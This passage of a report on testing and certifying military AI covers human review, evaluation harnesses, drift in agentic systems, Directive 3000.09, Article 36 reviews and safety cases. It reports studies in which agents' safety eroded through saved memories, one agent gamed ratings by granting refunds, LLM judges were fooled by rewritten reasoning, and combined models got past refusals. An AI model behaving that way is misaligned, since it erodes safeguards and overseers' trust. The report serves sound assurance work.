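Planted errors are necessary because a good tool makes too few mistakes of its own to test how well the staff catches them. If 97 per cent of its plans are valid, 100 plans will contain about three faulty ones. Even if the staff catches all three, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its catch rate is at least about 37 per cent. Showing a rate of at least 90 per cent would again take 29 catches in a row. Testers should spread the planted errors over many sessions, because a staff that sees several an hour will be unusually alert.

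Adding people can also make decisions worse. Suppose officers overrule DASH 3's best tool on one plan in ten, chosen at random, and substitute their own plans, of which 48 per cent are valid. The share of valid plans would fall from 97 to about 92 per cent. The officers would improve the result only if they overruled the tool mostly when it was wrong.

### Does human approval make a system safe?

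Armed forces often reassure critics by promising that a person will approve each action. As an argument for safety, this has five premises:

1. A person reviews each action before it happens.
2. The person has the time and information to recognise a bad action.
3. The person rejects the bad actions they recognise.
4. Rejecting a bad action prevents the harm.
5. The remaining errors are rare enough to accept.

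The April 2003 shooting shows how the first premise can fail. People had authorised the system's general state of readiness, but nobody separately approved the launch that killed the pilot. Similarly, an officer who approves a list of 50 targets with one click has not reviewed each action. Testers can check this premise by recording what each approval covers and which items the officer opened.

The crew in the Tornado incident made a decision, but they had only a minute and little information beyond what the system gave them. Operators may have even less time and information as software does more of the work. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund explains that a person "in" the loop helps to create a decision. With a person "on" the loop, the computer makes and ranks the recommendations, and the person makes the final choices. That person may never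 see the evidence behind an option that the software ranked low. Some reformers propose a legal minimum decision time, which would give people longer to think but not better information.

Officers may approve a recommendation they suspect is wrong if they have seen the software be right many times, or if they expect more blame for delay than for following its advice. Testers can measure how often this happens by planting errors, provided the test recreates the time pressure and chain of command of real operations.

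Rejecting a system's recommendation prevents harm only when doing nothing is safe. If an air-defence crew rejects a correct warning, the missile hits its target. Requiring human approval also can't make up for options the software leaves out. If it never shows a brigade commander the southern bridge, the commander can reject the northern one and still not learn of a better crossing.

Finally, the number of errors that get through depends on how many recommendations people review. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a day, 3 per cent are faulty and the staff catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones. About four faulty recommendations a week get through. If the system speeds up to 1,000 a day and the hurried staff catch only half the errors, the weekly number rises to 105.

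Human approval can still prevent many errors, and removing it in this example would let all 210 errors through. But an army should test how well it works, as it would any other safety device. The army could then make a narrower claim, such as that trained staff reject at least 90 per cent of certain planted errors when handling up to twenty recommendations an hour.

### The evaluation harness the Pentagon wants

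In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to run such tests (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, 2026). Their solicitation, called MYSTIC DEPOT, was for an evaluation harness, which is software that gives different AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the results. Companies had 13 days to respond.

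The solicitation has two parts. In the first, companies would develop benchmarks for government work. They would have to break missions into measurable tasks, set baselines and scoring criteria, and stop developers from gaming the tests. The second part is the harness, which should accept any company's model and work on classified networks, including ones with no outside connection. It should also simulate failing communications, run automated attacks on the models and monitor them continuously.

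The harness would let experts compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, and record workload and usability. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asks in its solicitation whether the combined teams achieve better results than either people or AI alone. That comparison would fill the main gap in the published DASH results. The Pentagon also asks companies to establish what counts as a good score. This is the hardest part for planning tasks, and a standard interface does not make it easier.

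The government also wants to assess new models as they are released, which conflicts with the plan to test them with people. An automated test harness can run a model through 10,000 written problems overnight, but a staff of ten officers needs days to work through a few dozen.

The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was comparing models from OpenAI and Google using "power users" in five military theatre commands. Power users can find problems quickly, but operational testing requires typical users, and ordinary staff officers may be worse at spotting a bad answer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected that every month or two rival companies would release models with capabilities similar to Anthropic's best. At that pace, a model could be replaced before a full trial with ordinary staffs was finished.

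## When the system changes after it has been tested

The currency of evidence is how long a test result still supports a claim about a system in use, and through which changes. Suppose the truck-spotting drone found 299 trucks out of 299 in June, and the brigade still flies it in November. The June flights remain good evidence that the camera mount survives a landing. They are weaker evidence that the drone finds trucks, because the trees have lost their leaves, and weaker still if the contractor retrained the recogniser in September. In that case, the June result is still accurate, but the brigade is using it to support a claim about a different model in a different landscape.

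### Four sources of change

| Source of change | Example | Is it in the software record? | Earlier evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | A supplier replaces the language model in a command system | Yes, if the supplier announces it | Tests of the surrounding software, such as access controls |
| Retraining | A contractor adds snow photographs to the drone's training data | Yes | Tests of the hardware, but not of recognition, even in summer |
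| Changed environment | The enemy starts to use nets | No | Results for conditions that still occur |
| Memory or tools gained in service | A planning assistant saves notes on past operations or gains access to a new database | Often not | Results for the assistant without the notes or the database |

Armies already give each software version a number and retest when the number changes. The Pentagon's rule on fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release will strain this routine, but testers will still know when a retest is needed. Changes that don't appear in the software record are harder to handle because nothing prompts a new test.

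Engineers call this kind of gradual change drift. Data drift is a change in the system's inputs, and behavioural drift is a change in how the system responds to them. A monitor that compares incoming images with the training images might detect the nets, but it would miss a planning assistant that has begun to respond differently to the same reports. In an August 2026 study of agentic command systems, Richard and colleagues found that monitoring is more mature for data than for agent behaviour.

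### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pentagon's AI office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. It builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System and on software from Lumbra, a smaller company that coordinates AI agents. The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but did not describe the tests. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing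 concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

A tester can compare the drone's answer with one photograph. An agent that prepares options against an enemy artillery battery might query three databases, hand part of the work to a second agent, read its own notes from last week and then decide to consult a fourth source. Testers have to judge this whole path, which researchers call a trajectory. The final option can look sensible even when the agent made a mistake along the way, such as relying on a three-day-old position for the battery.

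### Why the link from evidence to claim weakens

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They counted a practice only if a document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice relies on, and found eight, which they sorted into four groups.

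| Group | Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | It gains tools after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on earlier steps |
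| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows without a declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | It receives another agent's output instead of the tester's |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It works faster, and changes more, than the operator can follow |

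Their main argument concerns the assurance case, a structured argument linking evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a given use. For the drone, the claim might be that it finds 99 per cent of trucks on summer roads, and the evidence is the 299 successes. The argument linking them is that the brigade flies the same drone in the same conditions. Richard and colleagues contend that, with agents, the claim and the evidence can both be sound while this linking argument fails. An army could then hold an accurate test report that meets every procedural requirement and still have little reason to expect the tested behaviour in service. More tests of the same kind would not help, because another thousand runs with an empty memory would only measure more precisely a version of the agent that is not in use.

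In place of broad claims such as "this agent is reliable", the researchers derive ten narrower ones.

| Group | Claim that testers could try to support |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent is trusted only for a defined role and context |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
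| Stability | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
| Stability | Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified |
| Stability | Authorised corrections reach all the relevant stored information in time |
| Composability | Testers re-establish confidence for the assembled system, and can measure, limit and explain any departure from how its parts behaved alone |
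| Composability | Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents |
| Composability | Testers can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread |
| Composability | Testers can detect and characterise new capabilities or goals that arise from the combination |

Testers might use a second language model to recognise bad plans at scale, but such judges can be misled. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Testing models separately can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. In another experiment, an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3 per cent of the time on its own.

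The study covers only public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice on test ranges may already fill some of the gaps. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running experiments, and discussed them with a dozen experts from among their own contacts. Their work therefore shows where an assurance case needs more support, but does not measure how much less reliable an agent becomes in service.

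They also derived no claims for supervisability, because the evidence would have to come from studies of human operators, which their review did not cover. This omission matters for Agent Network, whose main public safeguard is that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to prepare an option and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, it will get all 20 right about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one option in five will contain at least one mistake.

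The steps are probably not independent, because each works from the output of earlier ones and several may rely on the same source. But if every step succeeds 99 per cent of the time in service, dependence can't make the result much worse. Twenty steps that each fail 1 per cent of the time can introduce mistakes into at most 20 per cent of the options, so at least 80 per cent are free of mistakes. If the errors always occurred together, 99 per cent of the options would be free of mistakes.

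For example, suppose a shared data feed is good on 95 per cent of missions, when each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, and poor on the other 5 per cent, when each step is 82 per cent reliable. The average step still succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but the share of options completed without a mistake rises to about 93 per cent. This improvement is fragile because, with a poor feed, the agent completes only about 2 per cent of options without a mistake. An enemy who can jam the feed every day can therefore make the agent almost useless.

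The more serious doubt is whether each step will still be 99 per cent reliable in service. Testers may have measured each step using clean inputs that they prepared, whereas in service the fifteenth step receives whatever the first fourteen produced. If small inaccuracies build up and reliability falls to 97 per cent for each of the last ten steps, the chance of a faultless run drops to 67 per cent. But an agent can also notice and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs half of them in time, and each step stays 99 per cent reliable, about 90 per cent of its options will be sound.

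Results for the whole task can thus differ widely even when the figure for a single step is the same. So testers have to run the whole task many times and count complete runs, just as they count the drone's flights instead of its video frames.

### An agent after a month in service

A hypothetical agent maintains a brigade's picture of enemy positions. On 1 June it passes its tests, including 300 cases where it must not mark a position as "confirmed" without two separate sources. Over the next month of work, it saves notes so that officers coming on shift do not have to start again. Nobody changes the model, the software or the tools.

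The busy staff quickly approve options when the positions are confirmed and send back those with uncertain positions, and the agent's notes come to reflect this. On 1 July, the agent marks a position as confirmed based on one report. The software record is identical to the one from 1 June, so no retest is due, and the officer on duty may not notice the change. In a similar scenario set in a naval task group, Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can hand over its own inferences mixed with real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart.

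The June tests are still good evidence about the agent with an empty memory. To apply them to the agent in use, the army would need to argue that the notes do not affect how it treats sources, and experiments on civilian agents give reason to doubt that.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent work through programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests before this and 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies, although its underlying model was the same. The researchers also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded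 that refunds earn high ratings.

Memories that are irrelevant to a task can still change how a model performs it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with notes about the user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels. The models had to choose settings for a software tool, for instance whether to run a quick or a comprehensive data check. Notes that showed a trait such as impatience pushed 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings in a harmful direction, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral notes.

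The percentages don't carry over to the brigade. Dabas and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios with a large effect, and Shao and colleagues used ten queries per checkpoint, a small sample for dating the collapse they saw. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the general assumption that unchanged software means unchanged behaviour. Benchmarks for this problem are starting to appear. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers 36 types of risk from misleading material in an agent's memory, and includes memories that keep updating.

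To check its own agent, the brigade can copy the memory on 1 July and run the 300 cases again, once with the notes and once without. If the agent breaks the two-source rule only with the notes, testers can remove notes in batches until they find the ones responsible. The search is much easier if the agent recorded each note's origin when saving it, but Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely do this.

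### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to freeze the system. Freezing the drone's recogniser does little harm until the season changes. Freezing the brigade's agent would mean erasing its notes at every change of shift, which defeats the purpose of having them. As a compromise, an army could freeze the parts that take action and let only the memory change, though the notes can still influence what the frozen parts do. It could also keep a copy of the agent exactly as tested and give it a sample of the live reports. Differences between the two agents' responses would show how far the working agent has changed. Somebody has to review those differences, because some will be legitimate results of the working agent learning facts that the copy lacks.

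Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. This can happen even when the average score rises. If a retrained recogniser detects seven trucks it used to miss but misses four it used to detect, its score on 100 trucks rises from 90 to 93, but a brigade heading for a forest is worse off if all four were under trees.

Ordinary regression tests check for identical output each time, but an agent's output varies even when nothing has changed. Testers first have to run the unchanged agent repeatedly to measure its normal variation, then look for changes larger than that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95 to 92 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about 1,060 runs before the change and 1,060 after it. At ten minutes a run, each set would occupy one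 machine for just over a week. With 100 runs in each set, they would usually find no significant difference and could easily mistake that for proof that the agent is unchanged.

Monitoring in service covers situations that no tester thought of, but it takes time to detect a problem. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and 1 per cent are wrong. An alarm set to go off at five wrong actions in a day will give a false alarm about once every ten months. If the error rate then jumps to 4 per cent, the alarm will take 2.7 days on average to go off, and by then the agent will have made about 11 wrong actions. The delay will be longer if staff don't learn by evening which of the day's actions were wrong. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may also adjust to a slow decline and never raise an alarm, so it needs a fixed reference such as the frozen twin.

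With staged release, one battalion gets the new version first. If that battalion flies 100 missions, a fault that affects one mission in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10 per cent chance. Meanwhile, the other battalions keep the old version, which the enemy may have learned to defeat. Staged release does little to address changes caused by the agents' memory, because each battalion's agent will save different notes.

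Rollback returns a system to its last tested state, which is quick for a drone if the army has kept the old software. An agent that rolls back to 1 June loses a month of useful notes along with the harmful ones. Deleting only the harmful notes is difficult, because the agent may have copied them into summaries or passed them to other agents. Telling an agent to be careful with its memories is a weaker remedy. When Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered only to 66.9 per cent.

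Finally, an approval can be set to expire, for example after 30 days, after 1,000 tasks or when the agent gains a new tool. A named official would then have to renew it on fresh evidence. Some proposed laws would make retesting compulsory. Richard and colleagues draw on practices from other industries, such as the periodic safety reviews of nuclear power stations. American regulators let makers of medical devices get a limited range of changes approved in advance. A similar rule for military AI would spare an army from starting again after each small update.

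An approval with an expiry date may lapse in the middle of a battle. If commanders can extend it with a signature, they probably will, and the date will have little effect. A fixed limit is also poorly suited to sudden change, since an approval valid for 100 rounds would still have been in force when the service agent collapsed at round 60. It would be better for approval to expire when the system's behaviour changes, but Richard and colleagues do not settle how large a change should force a retest or a rollback.

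### When the first failure is lethal

Testers cannot see how a month of accumulated memory affects a system until that month has passed, so some evidence can come only from service. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field the system becomes a continuing one. That is reasonable for an agent that drafts supply plans, because officers can correct a bad plan and improve the agent.

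Monitoring with rollback doesn't work for lethal action if the monitor learns from outcomes. In the example above, the agent made about 11 wrong actions before the alarm. If those actions were strikes, people would have been wrongly killed before the monitor detected the change, and rollback can't reverse that. Errors also add up quickly at the pace of recent operations. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He was not describing targets chosen by AI, but at that volume, an unnoticed change that made one more strike in 100 wrong would produce about 130 more wrong strikes.

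Monitoring is more useful when it includes harmless signs that come before a failure. The brigade could count how often its agent confirms a position from a single source, and notice a rise before anyone fired. This works only for signs that somebody thought to count, and testers must first show that the sign comes before the failure.

The army can also use runtime assurance to block the dangerous action. A separate monitor could withhold any target that lacks two sources, whatever the agent's notes contain. Tests of that rule remain valid when the agent changes, provided that the agent can't alter the rule or supply the second source itself. However, the monitor can't detect when both sources are wrong.

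Monitoring can extend the time a test result remains valid, but it can't replace testing where the first failure would kill someone. If an agent has changed in an untested way and no separate safeguard would stop a wrongful strike, the army should return it to its last tested state or remove it from targeting until testers have examined its current state.

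## What certification means and which rules already exist

An army that has taken a changed agent out of targeting needs a way to decide when the agent can return to that work. New test results help, but someone with authority still has to declare what they establish, and that declaration is called certification. A full certificate covers six questions, shown here for a hypothetical armed version of the truck-spotting drone.

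| Question | Answer on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Who attests? | The army's weapon safety board |
| To what standard? | At most one engagement in 1,000 hits something other than an army truck, at 95 per cent confidence |
| On what evidence? | 2,995 trial engagements without such an error |
| For what use? | Roads in a named district, by day, without snow or fog, with a named software version |
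| Until when? | For one year, or until anyone retrains the recogniser |
| With what effect if the board refuses? | Units may not fit warheads |

If a certificate does not specify a use, a commander can take a drone certified on summer roads into a winter forest. A certificate with no expiry date stays in force even after the contractor retrains the model. A standard such as "safe and reliable" is little better than none, because two boards could reach opposite conclusions from the same test report without either making a mistake.

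Several other official acts resemble certification but answer different questions.

| Act | Question | Who answers | If the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | How did the drone behave under these conditions? | Testers | Nothing follows automatically |
| Accreditation of a simulation | Is the simulator good enough to supply evidence for this use? | The service's test organisation | Testers may not count its runs as results |
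| Legal review | Would using the weapon break the law? | Government lawyers | The state may not lawfully use it in those circumstances |
| Certification | Does the drone meet the standard for this use? | The named authority | Units may not use it that way |
| Fielding decision | Is the drone worth putting into service, given need, cost and time? | The official in charge of the purchase | The army does without it |

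The official label does not always match what was done. When the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency "accredited" two computer-vision models, it was judging the models themselves against set criteria, which is closer to certification. An army can also field a drone without certifying it, as when somebody openly accepts the risk in an emergency.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins while a state is still studying or developing the weapon. Britain and China are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

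Lawyers need test data to decide whether an autonomous weapon passes legal review. The law forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Where targets are rare, a weapon that attacked everything the detector flagged would hit about 53 wrong objects for every right one, and it would almost certainly fail the review for use there. The same detector might pass for a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. The lawyers therefore need error rates for the setting and the mix of objects the weapon will meet.

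Passing a legal review also doesn't prove that a system is reliable. A drone that misses nine out of ten tanks but never attacks anything else may be lawful. Article 36 sets no minimum amount of testing and gives no outside body a right to see the result, so other countries may be unable to tell a careful review from a careless one. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" that needs a review.

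### Which American weapons need senior approval

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. The need for approval depends mainly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

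| Version of the drone | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed; marks trucks on a screen | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed; the operator picks one truck and the drone homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed; the operator picks a particular convoy and the drone attacks trucks in it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed; the drone attacks any army truck it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
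| Interceptor that defends a crewed base against a mass drone attack, with a supervisor who can stop it | Autonomous but exempt | No |

An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank, so a weapon ordered to attack every T-72 in an area counts as autonomous. Two more exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

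These rules on which systems need senior review match the risk of error only loosely. The drone that homes in on a chosen truck needs no such review, although its recogniser could still confuse the truck with an ambulance in the last few seconds. Exempting supervised defences makes some sense, because a crew cannot deliberate over each shot when dozens of missiles arrive together. But the exemption would probably cover Patriot, which shot down two friendly jets in 2003 under human supervision.

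The exemptions apply only to the senior review. All armed systems the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must still go through realistic developmental and operational testing, however the Pentagon buys them. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably does not cover planning software such as Maven, even when a staff takes its targets from the software.

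### What the senior reviewers check

Three officials conduct each review. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the review before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the review before fielding.

At the first review they look at the design and the plans for testing. At the second they must verify, among other things, that:

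- testers have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do
- engineers have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use that could cause failures
- trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off
- lawyers have completed their review.

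The demand for fast reprogramming suits a war like Ukraine's, where countermeasures appear within weeks, but it also means that an approved weapon may soon run different software. After initial operational testing, the services must therefore test further changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where they can.

The weakest part of the directive is its standard for testing. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the chance and consequences of failure are as small as they should be, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Reviewers could accept one wrongful attack in 1,000 for one weapon and reject one in 100,000 for another. There is a case for this flexibility, since an interceptor over open sea and an armed drone over a town should not have to meet the same limit.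 But the directive contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so a programme manager cannot work out from it how many trials to run. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on such thresholds.

Approval has no end date, but a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Someone has to judge whether a retrained recogniser is substantially different. This rule does not apply if the enemy starts using nets and nobody modifies the drone, although the service must still monitor for changes that call for more testing.

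If the officials refuse, the service may not develop or field the weapon. But in cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. A waiver removes this senior check on the evidence, but the weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed. The waiver clause sets no time limit and requires no public notice. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

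Outsiders know little about how demanding the reviews are in practice. While the 2012 version was in force, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon approved, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was rigorous. Rigour may explain the lack of submissions, but programmes may also have kept an operator choosing the targets to avoid the review, or had no autonomous weapon ready to submit. With no submissions, there was also no evidence of whether the review would catch a bad weapon.

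The directive sets out a procedure for approval, though supporters and critics have sometimes treated it as a ban. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, the laboratory research and field experiments that come before prototypes. A programme can therefore spend years choosing data and training models before its first review.

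### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September. As of early December, no new version was publicly known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publicising it. The 2023 text remains the latest known version, and outsiders cannot yet tell what the rewrite will require of testers.

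While the work was under way, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions. These definitions determine which weapons get the extra scrutiny. Suppose a new text let "specific target group" include every vehicle of one type inside a marked area. The drone that attacks any army truck it finds would then count as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior approval, even though its recogniser and error rate had not changed. A narrower definition could instead require review of some homing drones that now avoid it.

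### Test procedures and the software route

The directive requires operational testing but gives few methods for it. The methods are in Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational and live-fire testing. The manual applies to AI systems bought by any route, including secret programmes, but excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for testing them mature.

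These systems must still be tested despite the exclusion. Under Directive 3000.09, an agent trained by reinforcement learning that flies an armed jet and picks its own targets would need realistic operational testing and, unless an exemption applies, senior approval. Its testers would have to devise their own procedures, so reviewers would have to judge those procedures as well as the results.

The manual also does not create a certificate for AI. Its one sentence on certification makes the programme manager responsible for completing any certificates that other rules require. Each programme sets its own criteria for retesting after fielding, so two programmes with similar recognisers could retest at very different points.

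Much of the software that uses AI reaches American forces through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a purchasing process for programmes that release new versions often. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether its rules are clear enough for a programme office to know what to do. They worked through the planning stage for an imaginary AI system that recommends targets, and then for ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance explicit, partial or absent.

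| Concern | Rating for the targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The AI-specific content is in supplementary guidance, outside the core rules |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum requirements for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and configuration |
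| Management after release | Partial | Set triggers for retraining and renewed authorisation |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or checkpoint for verifying it |

The core rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from the AI and not just from loose rules. The missing release record may be the most serious gap for certification, because a certificate covers a particular version. Without a record linking the fielded software to its data and model, a programme cannot show that it is using the version the authority approved.

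The favourable rating for testing depends on programme offices finding and applying the supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Lugo and Davis warn that offices that miss it may fall back on tests designed for predictable software. Only one analyst assigned the ratings, which assess documents, not the conduct of real programmes. Lugo and Davis also leave Manual 5000.101 out of their list of the main documents, although it would narrow one of the gaps they found. The manual requires programmes to write down what will trigger new operational tests, but lets each programme choose its own triggers.

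### Britain's safety cases

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a directive on dependable AI. It makes senior officers in the main parts of defence responsible for AI and requires teams to manage its risks throughout a system's life. JSP 936 applies alongside Britain's older safety rules, which are based on the safety case, an assurance case about safety.

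For the armed drone, the top claim might be that it will not attack civilian vehicles on the approved roads. The team would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the recogniser rejects ambulances as targets, that the drone stays inside its area and that the operator can stop it in time. Each claim would need its own evidence. The method suits new technology because it does not prescribe particular tests. If a conventional test makes no sense for a neural network, the team can offer other evidence and justify it.

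That freedom makes safety depend heavily on the people who check the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had drawn up its safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the crash. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

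The Nimrod was a familiar aircraft, and engineers could inspect its fuel system. A weak safety argument about a neural network would be harder to spot, and "the model has performed well so far" is the same kind of reasoning that failed in 2006. A useful safety case for AI therefore needs reviewers who can rerun tests and look for evidence against the claims. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority after the review to regulate military flying more independently, but an AI safety case for a drone would have to cover more than airworthiness.

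### NATO and China

NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI, and hoped to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn NATO's principles for using AI, such as reliability and traceability, into checks that governments and companies could apply. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO still described a common testing framework as an aim.

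A shared NATO standard could spare allies from repeating each other's tests. But member states buy and field most of the alliance's weapons themselves, so such a standard binds only the governments that adopt it. An ally could give the certificate some force by refusing to let an uncertified drone join a combined operation, though NATO could not stop the drone's owner from using it elsewhere.

China has published no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but its armed forces have general rules for testing equipment, which the Central Military Commission put into force in February 2022. Official summaries describe a sequence of performance tests, design approval, operational tests, approval for service and assessment in use. This resembles the American sequence, but the summaries do not show how testers treat learned models, what error rates they accept or how often they reject a system.

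In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China distinguished "unacceptable" systems from acceptable ones. The features of an unacceptable system included being impossible to stop once started and being able to evolve beyond human expectations. A weapon that often hit the wrong target might not meet this description if it could be switched off. The paper states a diplomatic position and gives no direct evidence of how China tests its weapons, and the lack of public rules doesn't show whether it tests them badly or well.

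### Where the military rules leave gaps

The published rules that apply to particular systems differ most in their standards and in what happens when those standards are not met.

| Rule | Who attests | Standard | Until when | Effect of an unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | The state that wants the weapon | International law | No set date | Use would be unlawful in those circumstances |
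| Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials | "Sufficient confidence" | Until a substantial modification | No development or fielding without a waiver |
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational testers | Effective and suitable for the mission | Until the programme's own criteria call for new tests | The fielding decision can still go ahead |
| British safety case | The official accountable for the risk | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | While the argument remains up to date | The system should not operate |

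None of them sets a maximum error rate for AI. A command system that runs on a language model and only recommends targets is probably outside both American documents, Directive 3000.09 and the manual. Its makers and users would still have general duties under the law of war and other purchasing rules.

### What aviation demands of software

Civil aviation has the most developed system for certifying software whose failure could kill people. A public authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, certifies each aircraft type, and airlines cannot carry passengers in a type without a certificate. The authority must also approve later changes to the design. Military aircraft have their own certification authorities, which often use the civil standards.

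The usual target for a large airliner is no more than about one failure likely to destroy the aircraft per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Authorities therefore accept evidence about how engineers built and checked the software. The main standard for this is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It sets five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

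One demand is traceability. For critical software, engineers must link each requirement for the aircraft to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one could do something nobody wanted.

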